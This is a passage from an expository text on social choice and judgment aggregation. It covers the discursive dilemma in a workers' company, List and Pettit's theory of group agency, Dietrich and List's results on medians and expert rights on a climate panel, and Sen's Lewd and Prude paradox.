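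The company could instead let the vote against the sacrifice stand and give up one of the premises. Pettit compares this with modus tollens, which infers that a claim is false because something it implies is false. It is hard to decide which premise to give up, because all three won by two to one. The company's judgments would exactly match B's if it gave up the premise about the danger, A's if it gave up the one about the measure, and C's if it gave up the one about the bearable loss.

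Under a sequential priority procedure, that choice depends on the order in which the company considers the propositions. The company decides each one by majority vote, unless its earlier decisions already determine the answer. If the sacrifice comes last, the company has already accepted all three premises and must accept the sacrifice. If a premise comes last, the company has already accepted the other two premises and rejected the sacrifice, so it must reject the last premise. With the same votes, the company makes the sacrifice under six of the 24 possible orders and keeps the pay rise under the other 18. Whoever sets the order can therefore often choose the decision, and if the company simply considers questions as they arise, the decision may depend on chance.

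A distance-based rule doesn't require an order. It selects the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance from the members' own sets. The simplest measure of distance counts disagreements over the four propositions. If the company accepts all four, including the sacrifice, it disagrees with each worker on one premise and on the sacrifice, for a total of six disagreements. If it adopts A's judgment set, it disagrees twice with B and twice with C, for a total of four. B's and C's sets also produce four disagreements, and every other consistent set produces more. The company must therefore break a three-way tie, but all three tied sets reject the sacrifice.

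That result depends on giving every disagreement equal weight. If a disagreement over a premise counts for more than three times as much as a disagreement over the conclusion, the rule selects the sacrifice. The company therefore has to choose weights instead of an order.

| Rule | Danger | Measure | Loss bearable | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on everything | yes | yes | yes | no (contradiction) |
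| Unanimity | silent | silent | silent | no |
| Worker C decides | yes | yes | no | no |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential, danger last | no | yes | yes | no |
| Distance-based, equal weights | tie | tie | tie | no |

### A group that reasons over its own record

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit conclude that the best way to avoid the impossibility result is to relax systematicity by giving some propositions priority over others. Their preference is easy to understand given the alternatives, since a company cannot choose how its workers will disagree, cannot act on many questions if it stays silent, and has little reason to exist as a joint enterprise if one worker decides everything. Systematicity is also the hardest condition to defend, for the reasons Mongin gave.

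Pettit also argues that the dilemma arises over time even for groups that never agree on reasons. In many groups, members vote for the same policy on different grounds, so there are no shared premises on which a chairperson could take a show of hands. But any group with a common purpose has to judge its opportunities and the best means to its ends, and these judgments build up into a record that will sooner or later constrain it, as earlier votes on taxes and defence constrained the political party.

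Suppose the workers' company declares in March that its wiring is seriously dangerous, in June that the proposed guards would work, and in September that its members could bear the loss of a pay rise. It first considers the pay sacrifice in December, when a fresh majority vote would reject it and so contradict the earlier judgments. Pettit argues that the company cannot keep accepting such conflicts, because actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all serve one purpose. It would lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. It also cannot restore consistency by abandoning an earlier judgment every time, since nobody could rely on a body whose past commitments never bound it. It may occasionally revise an earlier judgment, but it must often accept the conclusion its earlier judgments support, even if a majority would vote against that conclusion.

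Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason", and he calls groups that do it social integrates, in contrast to mere aggregates of people. He argues that a social integrate is an intentional subject, with beliefs and intentions of its own. If the workers' company follows the premise-based procedure, it will announce the sacrifice, defend it from its own findings and withhold the money, so Pettit thinks it makes better sense to say that the company favours the sacrifice. On an older view, which he attributes to Anthony Quinton, a group's belief is only a way of describing what all or most of its members believe, and the company must be against the sacrifice because most of its members are.

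He concedes that this is an unusual subject. It has no perception or memory apart from its members', its beliefs are acceptances or rejections with no degrees of confidence, and it usually has views only on matters related to its purpose.

The argument from the record does not fully justify the premise-based procedure. It shows that a group must generally respect its earlier judgments, but the earlier judgments need not be the reasons for the later ones. A company that wants its reasons to determine its decision therefore has to vote on the reasons first. If the company had voted on the sacrifice in March and on the danger in December, respect for the record could have committed it to denying a danger that most of its workers feared.

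### Holistic supervenience

List and Pettit hold that the workers' attitudes always fix the company's, even if the company can favour what all its workers oppose. In their terms, the group's attitudes supervene on the members' attitudes, which means that the group's cannot differ unless the members' do. This connection is between whole sets of judgments, so the company's judgment on one issue can depend on the workers' judgments on others.

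In a second company, all three workers might think the measure effective and the loss bearable but the danger slight. They would all oppose the sacrifice, as Pettit's workers do. But under the premise-based procedure, Pettit's company makes the sacrifice and the second company does not. So the workers' judgments on the danger, the measure and the loss, rather than their judgments on the sacrifice itself, determine the company's judgment on the sacrifice.

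List and Pettit call this holistic supervenience, meaning that the members' sets of attitudes across all the propositions determine the group's set of attitudes across them. They contrast it with proposition-by-proposition dependence, which leads to the failures that the 2002 theorem describes. Premise-based and sequential priority procedures make the group's attitudes depend holistically on its members' attitudes and keep the group's attitudes consistent and complete.

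The members' attitudes and the procedure together therefore determine the group's attitudes, even when the group holds a judgment that none of its members holds. But the workers set the procedure themselves, and they could replace it after their first unwelcome sacrifice. If they replaced it every time they disliked the result, they would be back to voting on conclusions.

### Must a group agent be rational?

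The case for premise-based voting assumes that a group agent should have consistent and complete judgments. In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, Sugden (2012) objects that a group may be an agent without being rational in this sense.

The pay vote gives the objection some force. The workers could vote down the sacrifice and pay themselves the rise, and the company could choose and carry out that action without any view of its own about the wiring. Sugden cites his earlier work on thinking as a team, part of a tradition in which members ask "What should we do?" rather than the self-interested person's "What should I do?". A team needs to answer the first question, but it is much less clear that it needs a complete and consistent theory of why the answer is right. Sugden also refers to his account of Hume, on which a theory of decision need not involve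 propositions.

Pettit's argument about the record is the best answer to Sugden's objection, but it works only for some groups. A company that has recorded a serious danger, an effective remedy and a bearable cost will find it hard to explain to an injured worker why it did nothing. Without such a record, the company avoids that difficulty, but its decisions must still be compatible in practice, since it cannot spend the same money on wages and on wiring. Sugden's objection therefore counts strongly against requiring completeness, and against requiring consistency on matters the group never has to act on or answer for, but it is weaker where one decision limits another.

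A more radical objection uses the impossibility results against List and Pettit. It assumes that a group intends something only if that intention follows from the members' attitudes by a rule such as majority. On this assumption, the company intends to keep the pay rise, whatever the chairperson deduces from the premises, and the impossibility results show that group agency, unlike individual agency, isn't rational. The dispute is then about whether workers who adopt a premise-based procedure thereby make its outcomes the company's intentions. List and Pettit have the stronger position here, because companies, courts and parliaments all bind their members by procedures that can produce unpopular outcomes.

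Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the conditions do not read naturally either as descriptions of how groups judge or as norms for how they should judge. The argument is persuasive for systematicity, which List and Pettit recommend giving up anyway. It is less persuasive for consistency, which Pettit defends as necessary for a group to pursue its purpose and keep people's trust.

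In a 2012 *Episteme* symposium on the book, one contributor described List and Pettit's approach as constructivist because it treats the discursive dilemma as a primary threat to group rationality and favours premise-based decisions, with qualifications, as the remedy. The alternative was an ecological approach, inspired by Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer, which judges the rationality of a practice by how well it suits its surroundings. The workers might, for example, have a custom of changing wages only with near-unanimous support, which could serve them well for decades without giving the company a coherent set of reasons. List and Pettit can accommodate this point, since they also assess a group's design by how accurate its judgments are and how well it withstands self-interested behaviour.

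*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (*Episteme*, 2012) questions the step from holistic supervenience to the autonomy of group agents. A redundant realist accepts that group agents exist but thinks that talk about them adds nothing to talk about individuals. List and Pettit regard Hobbes's theory as an example, because a group that has authorised one spokesman has no attitudes beyond his. By contrast, they hold that facts about their own group agents are not readily reducible to facts about the members and can't be predicted from them. The paper calls the inference from holistic supervenience to this conclusion invalid. It may be true that groups must often believe what few members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition must often depend on its members' attitudes to others, but neither claim entails that the group's attitudes are irreducible or unpredictable.

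The example of the workers' company supports this criticism. A clerk who knows the procedure can work out the company's decision in seconds from the three ballots, but not from the final column alone.

List and Pettit answer in their book that the autonomy they mean is a matter of what observers can know and usefully explain. Many different combinations of individual attitudes produce the same group attitude. The premise-based company favours the sacrifice in all 64 of the profiles already counted, and a supplier who wants to know whether it will order guards need not find out which profile is the actual one. This justifies speaking of the company's view as a convenient and sometimes indispensable way of explaining what it does. But the fact that many profiles give the same result does not show that an observer with enough time and access would miss anything by speaking only of the workers,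 and to that extent the redundant realist is right.

### Questions with more than two answers

The workers may also need to decide how large a sacrifice to make, which is awkward to express as yes-or-no propositions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the theory to questions with any number of possible answers. They begin with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition at an English agricultural fair, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, the one in the middle when the guesses are in order, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198 pounds.

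The median has several advantages over the average. It is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. A few absurd guesses cannot shift it far, and it works even for answers such as "likely" and "very likely", which people can rank but not add up. If we code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the median in a group with an odd number of members is the majority's answer.

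The median therefore inherits the majority's trouble with connected questions. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, all agreeing that the third figure is the product of the other two:

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
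| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Every expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians and the averages do not. The medians, 106,000 and 26 million, multiply to 2,756 billion, and the averages multiply to 3,090 billion.

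Dietrich and List prove that no rule avoids such problems while meeting six conditions. The rule must work for every combination of consistent individual answers, give consistent group answers and treat members equally. It must also satisfy issuewise independence, which is the familiar independence condition applied question by question. Pairwise neutrality requires that, when the group divides between two complete sets of answers, any subgroup that can carry the first set against everyone else can carry the second in the same way. Reinforcement monotonicity requires the group's answers to stay the same when another member adopts them. Averaging violates this last condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises when a member moves from 10 to 15.

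The theorem covers every problem in which some combination of answers to three or more questions is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one answer is removed. The experts' problem and the pay vote are both of this kind. Dietrich and List consider independence and reinforcement monotonicity the most doubtful of the six conditions, although they prove that a rule without them gives some member an opportunity to gain by misreporting.

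They conclude that the median rule does reasonably well overall. Suppose that members judge independently, are equally able, and each have a better than even chance of not guessing too low and a better than even chance of not guessing too high. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches 1. Contradictions also disappear in the limit, because the true answers are consistent with one another.

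Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Members of a group share evidence, talk to each other and are sometimes misled by the same clue. A second theorem requires only that members tend to be competent, meaning that circumstances that mislead them are less probable than equally strong circumstances that help them. Under the median rule, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy normally levels off short of certainty, and freedom from contradictions is no longer guaranteed.

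Two of the workers' ways to avoid inconsistency also apply here. The median rule is consistent if the profile is comonotonic, which means that for any two members, one gives an answer at least as high as the other's on every question. Some member then gives the median answer to every question, and the group adopts that member's answers. This is a special case of unidimensional alignment. The three experts come close to alignment, since Expert 3 gives the median answer on output per worker and the number of workers, but Expert 1 gives the median answer on total output.

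The other option is a premise-based rule, which takes the medians for some variables and calculates the rest. If the premises are output per worker and the number of workers, the panel puts total output at 2,756 billion euros. If they are the number of workers and total output, the panel keeps its figure of 2,900 billion for total output and has to raise output per worker to about 111,500 euros, higher than two of its three experts believe. The workers' company knew which of its judgments were reasons and which was the conclusion, but Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear way to tell in a system such as an economy or a climate, where the variables all affect one another.

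## A climate panel divides its expertise

The premise-based procedure counts every worker's vote on every premise equally, even if only one worker is an electrician. Many groups instead leave a question to the members who know most about it. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2004, final version 2008), Dietrich and List study groups that divide questions among experts this way and also promise to respect any judgment all their members share.

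Their first example is a panel that must judge three propositions: that carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, that there will be global warming, and that if emissions are above the threshold, there will be global warming. Call the conditional proposition the link. Half the members are experts on emissions, and the panel lets them settle whether emissions exceed the threshold. The other half, whom we can imagine as climate modellers, settle the link. Neither half has special authority over whether there will be warming, but the panel's constitution requires it to accept whatever all its members accept. Suppose they judge as follows:

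| | Above the threshold? | Link? | Warming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions experts | yes | no | no |
| Modellers | no | yes | no |
| Panel | yes | yes | no |

Each half of the panel holds consistent views. The emissions experts think that emissions have passed the threshold but that this won't bring warming. The modellers think that passing the threshold would bring warming but that emissions are still below it. The panel contradicts itself because it accepts each half's view in its own field, along with the view shared by all its members that there will be no warming.

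The workers who opposed the pay sacrifice also agreed on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. But the panel's problem does not involve majority voting and can arise between just two people. The 2002 theorem does not explain it either, because the panel satisfies neither anonymity nor systematicity.

One may doubt whether the panel should respect a unanimous judgment of this kind. Suppose there is one expert in each field, and warming will occur only if emissions are above the threshold and the link holds. Each expert has a 90 per cent chance of being right in their own field and a 60 per cent chance in the other's, their errors are independent, and either answer to each question was equally likely beforehand. Given the judgments in the table, the probability of warming is then about 73 per cent, although both experts reject it. If each expert's chance of being right in the other's field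 is instead 80 per cent, the probability of warming falls to about 48 per cent. Dietrich and List leave open whether a group finds the truth more reliably by respecting its experts or by respecting unanimity. They say this depends on the members' competence on each question and on how far their judgments depend on one another.

### Decisive members and connected agendas

The theorem about such groups applies first to individual members. It assumes minimal rights, meaning that at least two members are each decisive on some proposition and its negation. It does not matter who these members are or which propositions they control.

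Whether two such rights can conflict depends on how the propositions constrain each other. Two propositions *p* and *q* are conditionally dependent if some set *Y* of other judgments on the agenda, possibly empty, is consistent with one side of *p* (*p* or not-*p*) and one side of *q* (*q* or not-*q*) separately, but not with the two together. An agenda is connected if every two propositions on it are conditionally dependent.

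The panel's agenda passes this test. "Above the threshold" and "link" are each compatible with "no warming", but the three cannot all be true. So the threshold and the link are dependent, with "no warming" as *Y*. By the same inconsistency, the threshold and warming are dependent given the link, and the link and warming are dependent given that emissions exceed the threshold. A proposition and its own negation are inconsistent even when *Y* is empty, so there are no other pairs to check.

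On a finite agenda, two propositions are conditionally dependent exactly when they, or their negations, belong to the same minimally inconsistent set. The members of such a set cannot all be true, but if any one is removed, the rest can be. In the contract case, "contract", "breach" and "not both" form such a set, as do the three premises and "no sacrifice" in the pay vote. Both agendas are therefore connected, unlike the family's original agenda, whose two questions are independent.

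### The theorem and its proof

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 applies to any group of two or more members. If and only if the agenda is connected, no aggregation function that always gives consistent group judgments satisfies universal domain, minimal rights and the unanimity principle. The result holds even if the group may leave some questions open.

To prove the impossibility, suppose the agenda is connected, one member is decisive on *p* and not-*p*, and another is decisive on *q* and not-*q*. Because *p* and *q* are conditionally dependent, some side *p′* of *p*, some side *q′* of *q* and some set *Y* conflict only when all three are present.

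Suppose the first member accepts *p′* and everything in *Y*, which is possible because these are consistent, and fills in the remaining answers consistently. The second member does the same with *q′* and *Y*, and every other member copies one of the two. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this profile. The group must accept *p′* because the first member does, *q′* because the second does, and all of *Y* because everybody does, so its judgments are inconsistent.

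On the climate panel, *p′* is "above the threshold", *q′* is the link and *Y* contains only "no warming", which gives the table above. Other divisions of authority fail too. If the modellers decided on warming instead of the link, *Y* would contain only the link. Everyone would accept the link, the emissions experts would find emissions above the threshold and the modellers would deny that there will be warming, so the panel would again accept three propositions that cannot all be true.

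Conversely, a suitable rule exists whenever the agenda is not connected. In that case some *p* and *q* are not conditionally dependent. The group can take its judgment on *p* from one member and on *q* from another, and otherwise accept only what every member accepts. This rule works for all profiles and respects both rights and unanimity. The unanimous judgments are consistent with the first member's judgment on *p* and with the second member's judgment on *q*, since each member holds all the unanimous judgments. If the unanimous judgments were inconsistent with the two judgments together, *p* and *q* would be conditionally dependent, which they are not.

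Suppose the panel must also decide whether to publish its report in French, and a translator on the panel has authority over that question. The emissions expert can settle the threshold and the translator can settle the French edition without risking a contradiction. The rule may leave the link and warming undecided when members disagree about them. But if the panel must answer every question, it can always extend its judgments to a consistent and complete set.

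The French edition also shows how easily an agenda can fail to be connected. Dietrich and List describe connectedness as a mild degree of interconnection, yet it requires every pair of questions to be dependent, so an agenda with one irrelevant question is not connected. The panel would gain little from adding such a question, because the original contradiction would return if it still gave the threshold to one member and the link to another. Dietrich and List cover this case with a modified result that is more useful for designing a panel. Instead of requiring the whole agenda to be connected, it requires two members to be decisive on questions that depend on each other.

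### Which disagreements cause the contradiction

The panel contradicts itself as in the table only if its members disagree in a particular way. An emissions expert who finds emissions above the threshold and denies that there will be warming has to reject the link. A modeller who accepts the link and denies that there will be warming has to reject the claim about the threshold. So each half must reject what the other has found in its own field, while everyone agrees that there will be no warming, the question that joins the two fields.

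The panel can remain consistent when only one group rejects the other's expert judgment. If the emissions experts accept the link on the modellers' authority, they must expect warming, and the panel can accept all three propositions even if every modeller thinks emissions are too low. Disagreement about warming also causes no problem, because the unanimity principle doesn't apply if even one member expects warming. If the emissions experts find emissions below the threshold while the modellers accept the link, the panel can consistently say either that there will be warming or that there won't.

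The two halves can also contradict each other directly. Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, points out that in standard logic one cannot consistently deny both *u* and "if *u*, then *v*". Standard logic counts a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so anyone who denies the link must accept that emissions are above the threshold. If the emissions experts deny this and the modellers deny the link, their rights conflict without any appeal to unanimity. This problem disappears if the link is a claim about what high emissions would cause, which may be false even while emissions are low. The contradiction in the table remains on either reading.

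These patterns are rare if one simply counts profiles. In standard logic each member has four consistent and complete judgment sets, so a panel of one emissions expert and one modeller has 16 profiles. One produces the contradiction in the table, two produce the direct conflict, and the other 13 produce neither. With five experts in each field there are 1,048,576 profiles. Only one of these gives the contradiction in the table if each half must be unanimous to use its authority, but 256 do if each half decides by majority.

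Such counts probably understate the risk for a real panel. Members of the same profession share training and evidence, and may share a low opinion of the other profession's methods. Two such professions could easily distrust each other's findings and still agree that there is no cause for alarm.

### Rights for subgroups

Dietrich and List's panel gives authority to halves of its membership, so strictly it falls under their Theorem 2. They call a subgroup decisive on a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever everyone in the subgroup accepts it, and rejects it whenever everyone in the subgroup rejects it. When the subgroup is divided, the group may decide either way. Theorem 2 replaces minimal rights with the requirement that two subgroups with no shared members each be decisive on some proposition and its negation. The impossibility again holds if and only if the agenda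 is connected. The proof is the same, except that everyone in one subgroup accepts *p′* and *Y*, and everyone in the other accepts *q′* and *Y*.

Kretz gives a general condition that explains why the subgroups must share no members. He treats unanimity as a right that belongs to the group as a whole. A system of rights is then consistent if and only if, whenever groups hold rights over all the judgments in a minimally inconsistent set, at least one person belongs to all of those groups. On the climate panel, the emissions experts hold the right to "above the threshold", the modellers hold the right to the link, and the whole panel holds the right to "no warming". Nobody belongs to all three groups. If even one scientist belonged to both subgroups, these rights could not force the panel into the contradiction, because each of the three judgments would need that scientist's support and no consistent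 person accepts all three.

The condition also explains why one rights holder causes no conflict. Suppose only the emissions expert has a right. The panel must accept that expert's judgment on the threshold and any judgment all members share. The expert holds all of these judgments and is consistent, so they cannot conflict. The panel can settle its remaining questions by majority vote, one at a time, unless earlier answers already decide them, so the other members keep some influence. Conflict arises only when the panel must also accept a second rights holder's judgment that the first does not share.

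It is not enough for every two groups to overlap. Kretz imagines a company choosing among three candidates for a job in technical sales. Candidate *a* has sales experience and technical expertise, *b* has sales experience and communication skills, and *c* has technical expertise and communication skills. The hiring committee has members from human resources, sales, and research and development, and any two departments may together insist on one qualification:

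| Qualification | Departments that may insist on it | Candidates who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales experience | human resources, sales | *a*, *b* |
| Technical expertise | human resources, research | *a*, *c* |
| Communication skills | sales, research | *b*, *c* |

If human resources votes for *a*, sales for *b* and research for *c*, each pair of departments agrees on its qualification and can insist on it. The company must then hire someone with all three qualifications, but no such candidate exists. Any two of these subcommittees share a department, but no department belongs to all three. The problem disappears if only the whole committee can insist on one of the qualifications.

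### Rights only to accept or only to veto

Dietrich and List define a weaker power than full decisiveness. A member is positively decisive on a question if the group must accept whichever answer that member accepts. Theorem 1 still holds if two members have only this power. Each member has a complete judgment set, so the emissions expert always accepts one of the two answers about the threshold, and a consistent panel that accepts the expert's answer cannot accept the opposite one. An expert who can make the group accept either answer therefore fully controls the question.

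A member is negatively decisive if the group may accept an answer only if the member accepts it, so the member can veto either answer. Vetoes alone do not produce an impossibility if the group can leave questions open. A panel that accepts only what all its members accept gives everyone a veto on everything, respects unanimity and never contradicts itself. In the climate example, this panel would deny that there will be warming and take no view on the threshold or the link.

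If the group must have complete judgments, however, it can no longer leave a question undecided after a veto. When the emissions expert vetoes "below the threshold", the panel has to accept "above the threshold". An expert who can veto either answer therefore has full control over the question, and the impossibility result applies again.

The earlier court that needs all three judges for any finding escapes this result because each judge can block only a finding of breach, which is a much weaker power than being able to block either answer.

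### Probabilities instead of yes or no

One might blame the contradiction on making experts answer yes or no, since this hides how sure they are. Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, proves that the conflict remains when members state probabilities and the group combines them. Herzberg (2021) published a corrigendum to the article, but the basic conflict is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose a panel of two adopts each expert's probability in that expert's own field, and any probability that the two share:

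| | Above the threshold | Link | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions expert | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Modeller | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Panel | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Each expert's figures are coherent, but the panel's are not. If the chance that emissions are below the threshold is 10 per cent, and the chance that the link fails is also 10 per cent, then the chance that emissions are above the threshold and the link holds is at least 80 per cent. To be coherent, the panel must therefore put the probability of warming at 80 per cent or more.

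Stating probabilities does help when the experts are unsure. If each expert gave only 55 per cent to the proposition in their own field, the chance that both propositions are true could be as low as 10 per cent, and the panel could accept the shared figure for warming. Rounding the same opinions to yes or no would have produced a contradiction.

### Experts who rule on arguments

A panel may also divide authority over which arguments defeat which others. Li (2018), in *A paradox of expert rights in abstract argumentation*, studies this problem in a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. The framework records only which arguments attack which, and leaves out their content. Li's standard is to accept an argument if one rejects all its attackers, and to reject it if one accepts any of them. A pattern of attacks is stable if some way of accepting and rejecting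 the arguments meets this standard for every argument.

Li, in *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation*, an earlier workshop paper, gives an example with two economists on a World Bank committee. The committee is discussing whether to encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries, and considers three arguments:

- The bargain argument holds that a voluntary deal benefits both sides.
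- The ignorance argument holds that poor countries accept such deals because they don't know the dangers.
- The unfairness argument holds that they do know the dangers, but that the deals are unfair.

Both economists think the bargain argument attacks the unfairness argument. Brenda also thinks the ignorance argument attacks the bargain argument, while Alan thinks the unfairness argument attacks the ignorance argument. Each economist's view is stable.

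The committee lets Brenda rule on the relation between the ignorance and bargain arguments, and Alan on the relation between the unfairness and ignorance arguments. If it accepts only their rulings and the attack they agree on, the three arguments attack one another in a circle. If the committee accepts the ignorance argument, it must reject the bargain argument. It must then accept the unfairness argument, and therefore reject the ignorance argument. Starting by rejecting the ignorance argument leads to the same difficulty.

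Li proves that no rule always gives a stable result if it works for every profile of stable views, gives each of two members authority over the relation between some pair of arguments, and respects unanimity about attacks and defences. One argument defends another if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. Agreement about defences can conflict with a member's authority even when the members agree on no attacks. In Li's version of an 1881 American case, a whaler's dead whale washed ashore and a finder sold it. Two judges each arrange fairness, livelihood, effort and possession in a different chain of attacks, but they agree that fairness defends effort and that livelihood defends possession. If one judge rules on fairness and livelihood and the other on effort and possession, respecting the agreed defences forces the court to accept an attack that the first judge has ruled out.

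Li's result holds only if the committee must either accept or reject each argument. If the committee could call an argument undecided, it could do so for all three arguments in the circle. Dietrich and List's theorem is more robust because it applies even to groups that leave questions open.

Li originally claimed that the result did not follow from Dietrich and List's, but the 2018 article leaves the question open because it does not settle whether the agenda of possible attacks is connected. The agenda is connected when there are exactly three arguments. The circle is unstable only if all three attacks hold and none of the reverse attacks do, and changing any one of these six judgments makes it stable. Any two of the six are therefore conditionally dependent. The two theorems still make different assumptions, because Dietrich and List's unanimity principle also covers attacks that everyone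 denies, and Li's conditions do not.

### What the theorem means for the control desideratum

Minimal rights is a very weak form of List and Pettit's control desideratum, since it requires spheres for only two members, and each sphere may contain a single question. A group that cannot meet this requirement cannot give every member a sphere. The theorem therefore applies to any version of the desideratum that includes minimal rights, whether members' claims are based on expertise or personal freedom.

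A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that chapter 6 of *Group agency* shows that the desideratum holds under certain conditions. This is compatible with the book's impossibility result because, by Theorem 1, two members of a group that keeps universal domain, consistency and the unanimity principle can have spheres if and only if their questions do not depend on each other. Robust group rationality also requires complete judgments, so the book's groups cannot even give two members a veto over both answers to questions that depend on each other.

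How serious this is for group agents depends on how their members' spheres are related. Dietrich and List think independent spheres are rare in practice, and compare people who have them to people living on separate Robinson Crusoe islands. Pettit's argument that a group's judgments build up into a record gives this some support, because questions that look separate today may constrain each other once the group has to act on both. Still, a group agent can sometimes grant two spheres. For example, a company can let one employee choose her own pension plan and another his own working hours if nothing else on its agenda connects the two choices.

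The theorem also affects the epistemic desideratum, since a group may divide questions among experts to be more accurate. The same review lists a "distributed" premise-based procedure among the methods that List and Pettit consider compatible with robust group rationality. This procedure assigns different premises to different members and derives the conclusion from their answers. With the votes in the first table, the climate panel would predict warming against the judgment of every member. The procedure would preserve both experts' authority but violate the unanimity principle.

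For a panel that only wants to get the facts right, this may be a worthwhile trade-off, and if it isn't, the panel can overrule an expert without wronging anyone. But a member who claims authority over a private matter can object that the decision was not the group's to make, even if the group reached a better one.

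## Two readers and a scandalous book

The climate scientists had authority over the questions they knew most about. People also claim authority over matters that are their own business. Three decades before List and Pettit's first theorem, the economist Amartya Sen found that this kind of authority also conflicts with unanimity.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. You should be free to have pink walls or sleep on your belly even if a majority disapproves. Sen therefore required a society to let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes, a condition he called minimal liberalism. He proved that no society can guarantee even this, whatever its members' preferences, while also respecting every preference they all share.

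### One copy of the book

Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Lewd may read it, Prude may read it, or nobody may. They rank these outcomes as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

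Lewd likes the book, but likes the idea of Prude reading it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

"Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so the society lets Lewd decide between them and ranks "Lewd reads" higher. It likewise lets Prude decide between "nobody reads" and "Prude reads", and ranks "nobody reads" higher. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the society must too, by the Pareto principle. Its preferences form a cycle. If Lewd reads, the society ignores a preference that both men share. If Prude reads, the society violates Prude's right, and if nobody reads, it violates Lewd's.

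Sen concluded that "liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, explains why this caused a stir among economists, who had seldom questioned the principle. Much of their work judged outcomes only by how well they satisfied people's preferences, but respecting rights also requires knowing whose life each preference is about.

### Two copies

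In Dietrich and List's example, Lewd and Prude each have a copy of the book, so both, one or neither can read it. The society forms desires about three propositions: that Lewd reads the book, that Prude reads it, and that if Lewd reads it, so does Prude (the link). Lewd wants to read it and wants Prude to read it too, because he will enjoy it more if Prude is offended by it. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it as well, to find out what Lewd has been exposed to.

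| | Lewd reads? | Prude reads? | Link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | yes | yes | yes |
| Prude | no | no | yes |
| Society | yes | no | yes |

The society takes its first answer from Lewd, its second from Prude and its third from both, but these three answers are inconsistent. In the control theorem's terms, "Lewd reads" and "Prude does not read" are conditionally dependent given the link.

The two rights don't conflict by themselves, since Lewd can read the book whether or not Prude does. If the link is a conditional of standard logic, Lewd and Prude have 16 possible profiles, and only the one in the table causes a contradiction. In that profile, their rights lead to Lewd reading alone, which is the only outcome that makes the link false. Both men oppose that outcome, Lewd because he wants company and Prude because he wants nobody to read the book.

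### How Sen's theorem follows

Dietrich and List derive Sen's theorem by turning rankings into judgments, as they did with Arrow's. The resulting agenda is connected. Comparisons that share an outcome are dependent. For example, "Lewd reads is better than nobody reads" and "nobody reads is better than Prude reads" are each compatible with "Prude reads is better than Lewd reads", but the three together form a circle. Comparisons with no outcome in common are also dependent. If *w* is better than *x* and *y* is better than *z*, adding that *x* is better than *y* and *z* is better than *w* completes a circle. Theorem 1 therefore applies. On this agenda, minimal rights becomes minimal liberalism and the unanimity principle becomes the Pareto principle, which gives Sen's result.

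Lewd and Prude would describe the same event differently, perhaps as harmless pleasure and as moral corruption. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version of the theorem that holds even when people differ in this way.

### Beliefs and desires

The theorem applies equally to beliefs and desires, because it depends only on which propositions can be true together. Accepting "Lewd reads" may mean believing that he will read the book or wanting him to. Accepting "*x* is better than *y*" may mean believing that *x* is preferable or wanting *x* to be chosen when the options are *x* and *y*.

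If the two-copy table recorded forecasts instead of desires, it would matter less if the society dropped a judgment that everyone shares. Lewd would be predicting that both will read, and Prude that neither will. Each presumably knows his own plans best, so after comparing forecasts they would agree that Lewd will read and Prude won't. Both would then give up the link, and each would lose only a false belief.

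Desires need not change in this way. Prude already knows that Lewd wants to read, and this gives Prude no reason to want it himself. Both can still want the link when they know everything about each other, so a society that overrides it denies both something they want.

### When one member gives way

Dietrich and List prove three theorems about when rights and unanimity are compatible. They give each member a rights set, the set of questions that member may settle. A member might adopt the other members' judgments on every question in those members' rights sets. Dietrich and List call this deference when the rights rest on expertise, and empathy when the rights protect personal freedom.

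Theorem 3 implies that the conflict disappears if at least one member defers. Suppose Prude comes to want Lewd to read because Lewd wants to, but still doesn't want to read himself. Prude must then reject the link to be consistent. The two no longer agree on it, so the society can accept that Lewd reads, that Prude does not and that the link fails. If Lewd defers instead, by wanting Prude not to read, he reaches the same three judgments.

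One such member is enough because the society can adopt that member's whole judgment set. The set is consistent, it matches everyone else's judgments within their own fields, and it includes whatever all members accept. This rule proves that the conditions are compatible, but few societies would want to use it. In a society of a thousand people where only Prude defers, it would follow Prude on taxes and defence even if the other 999 disagreed.

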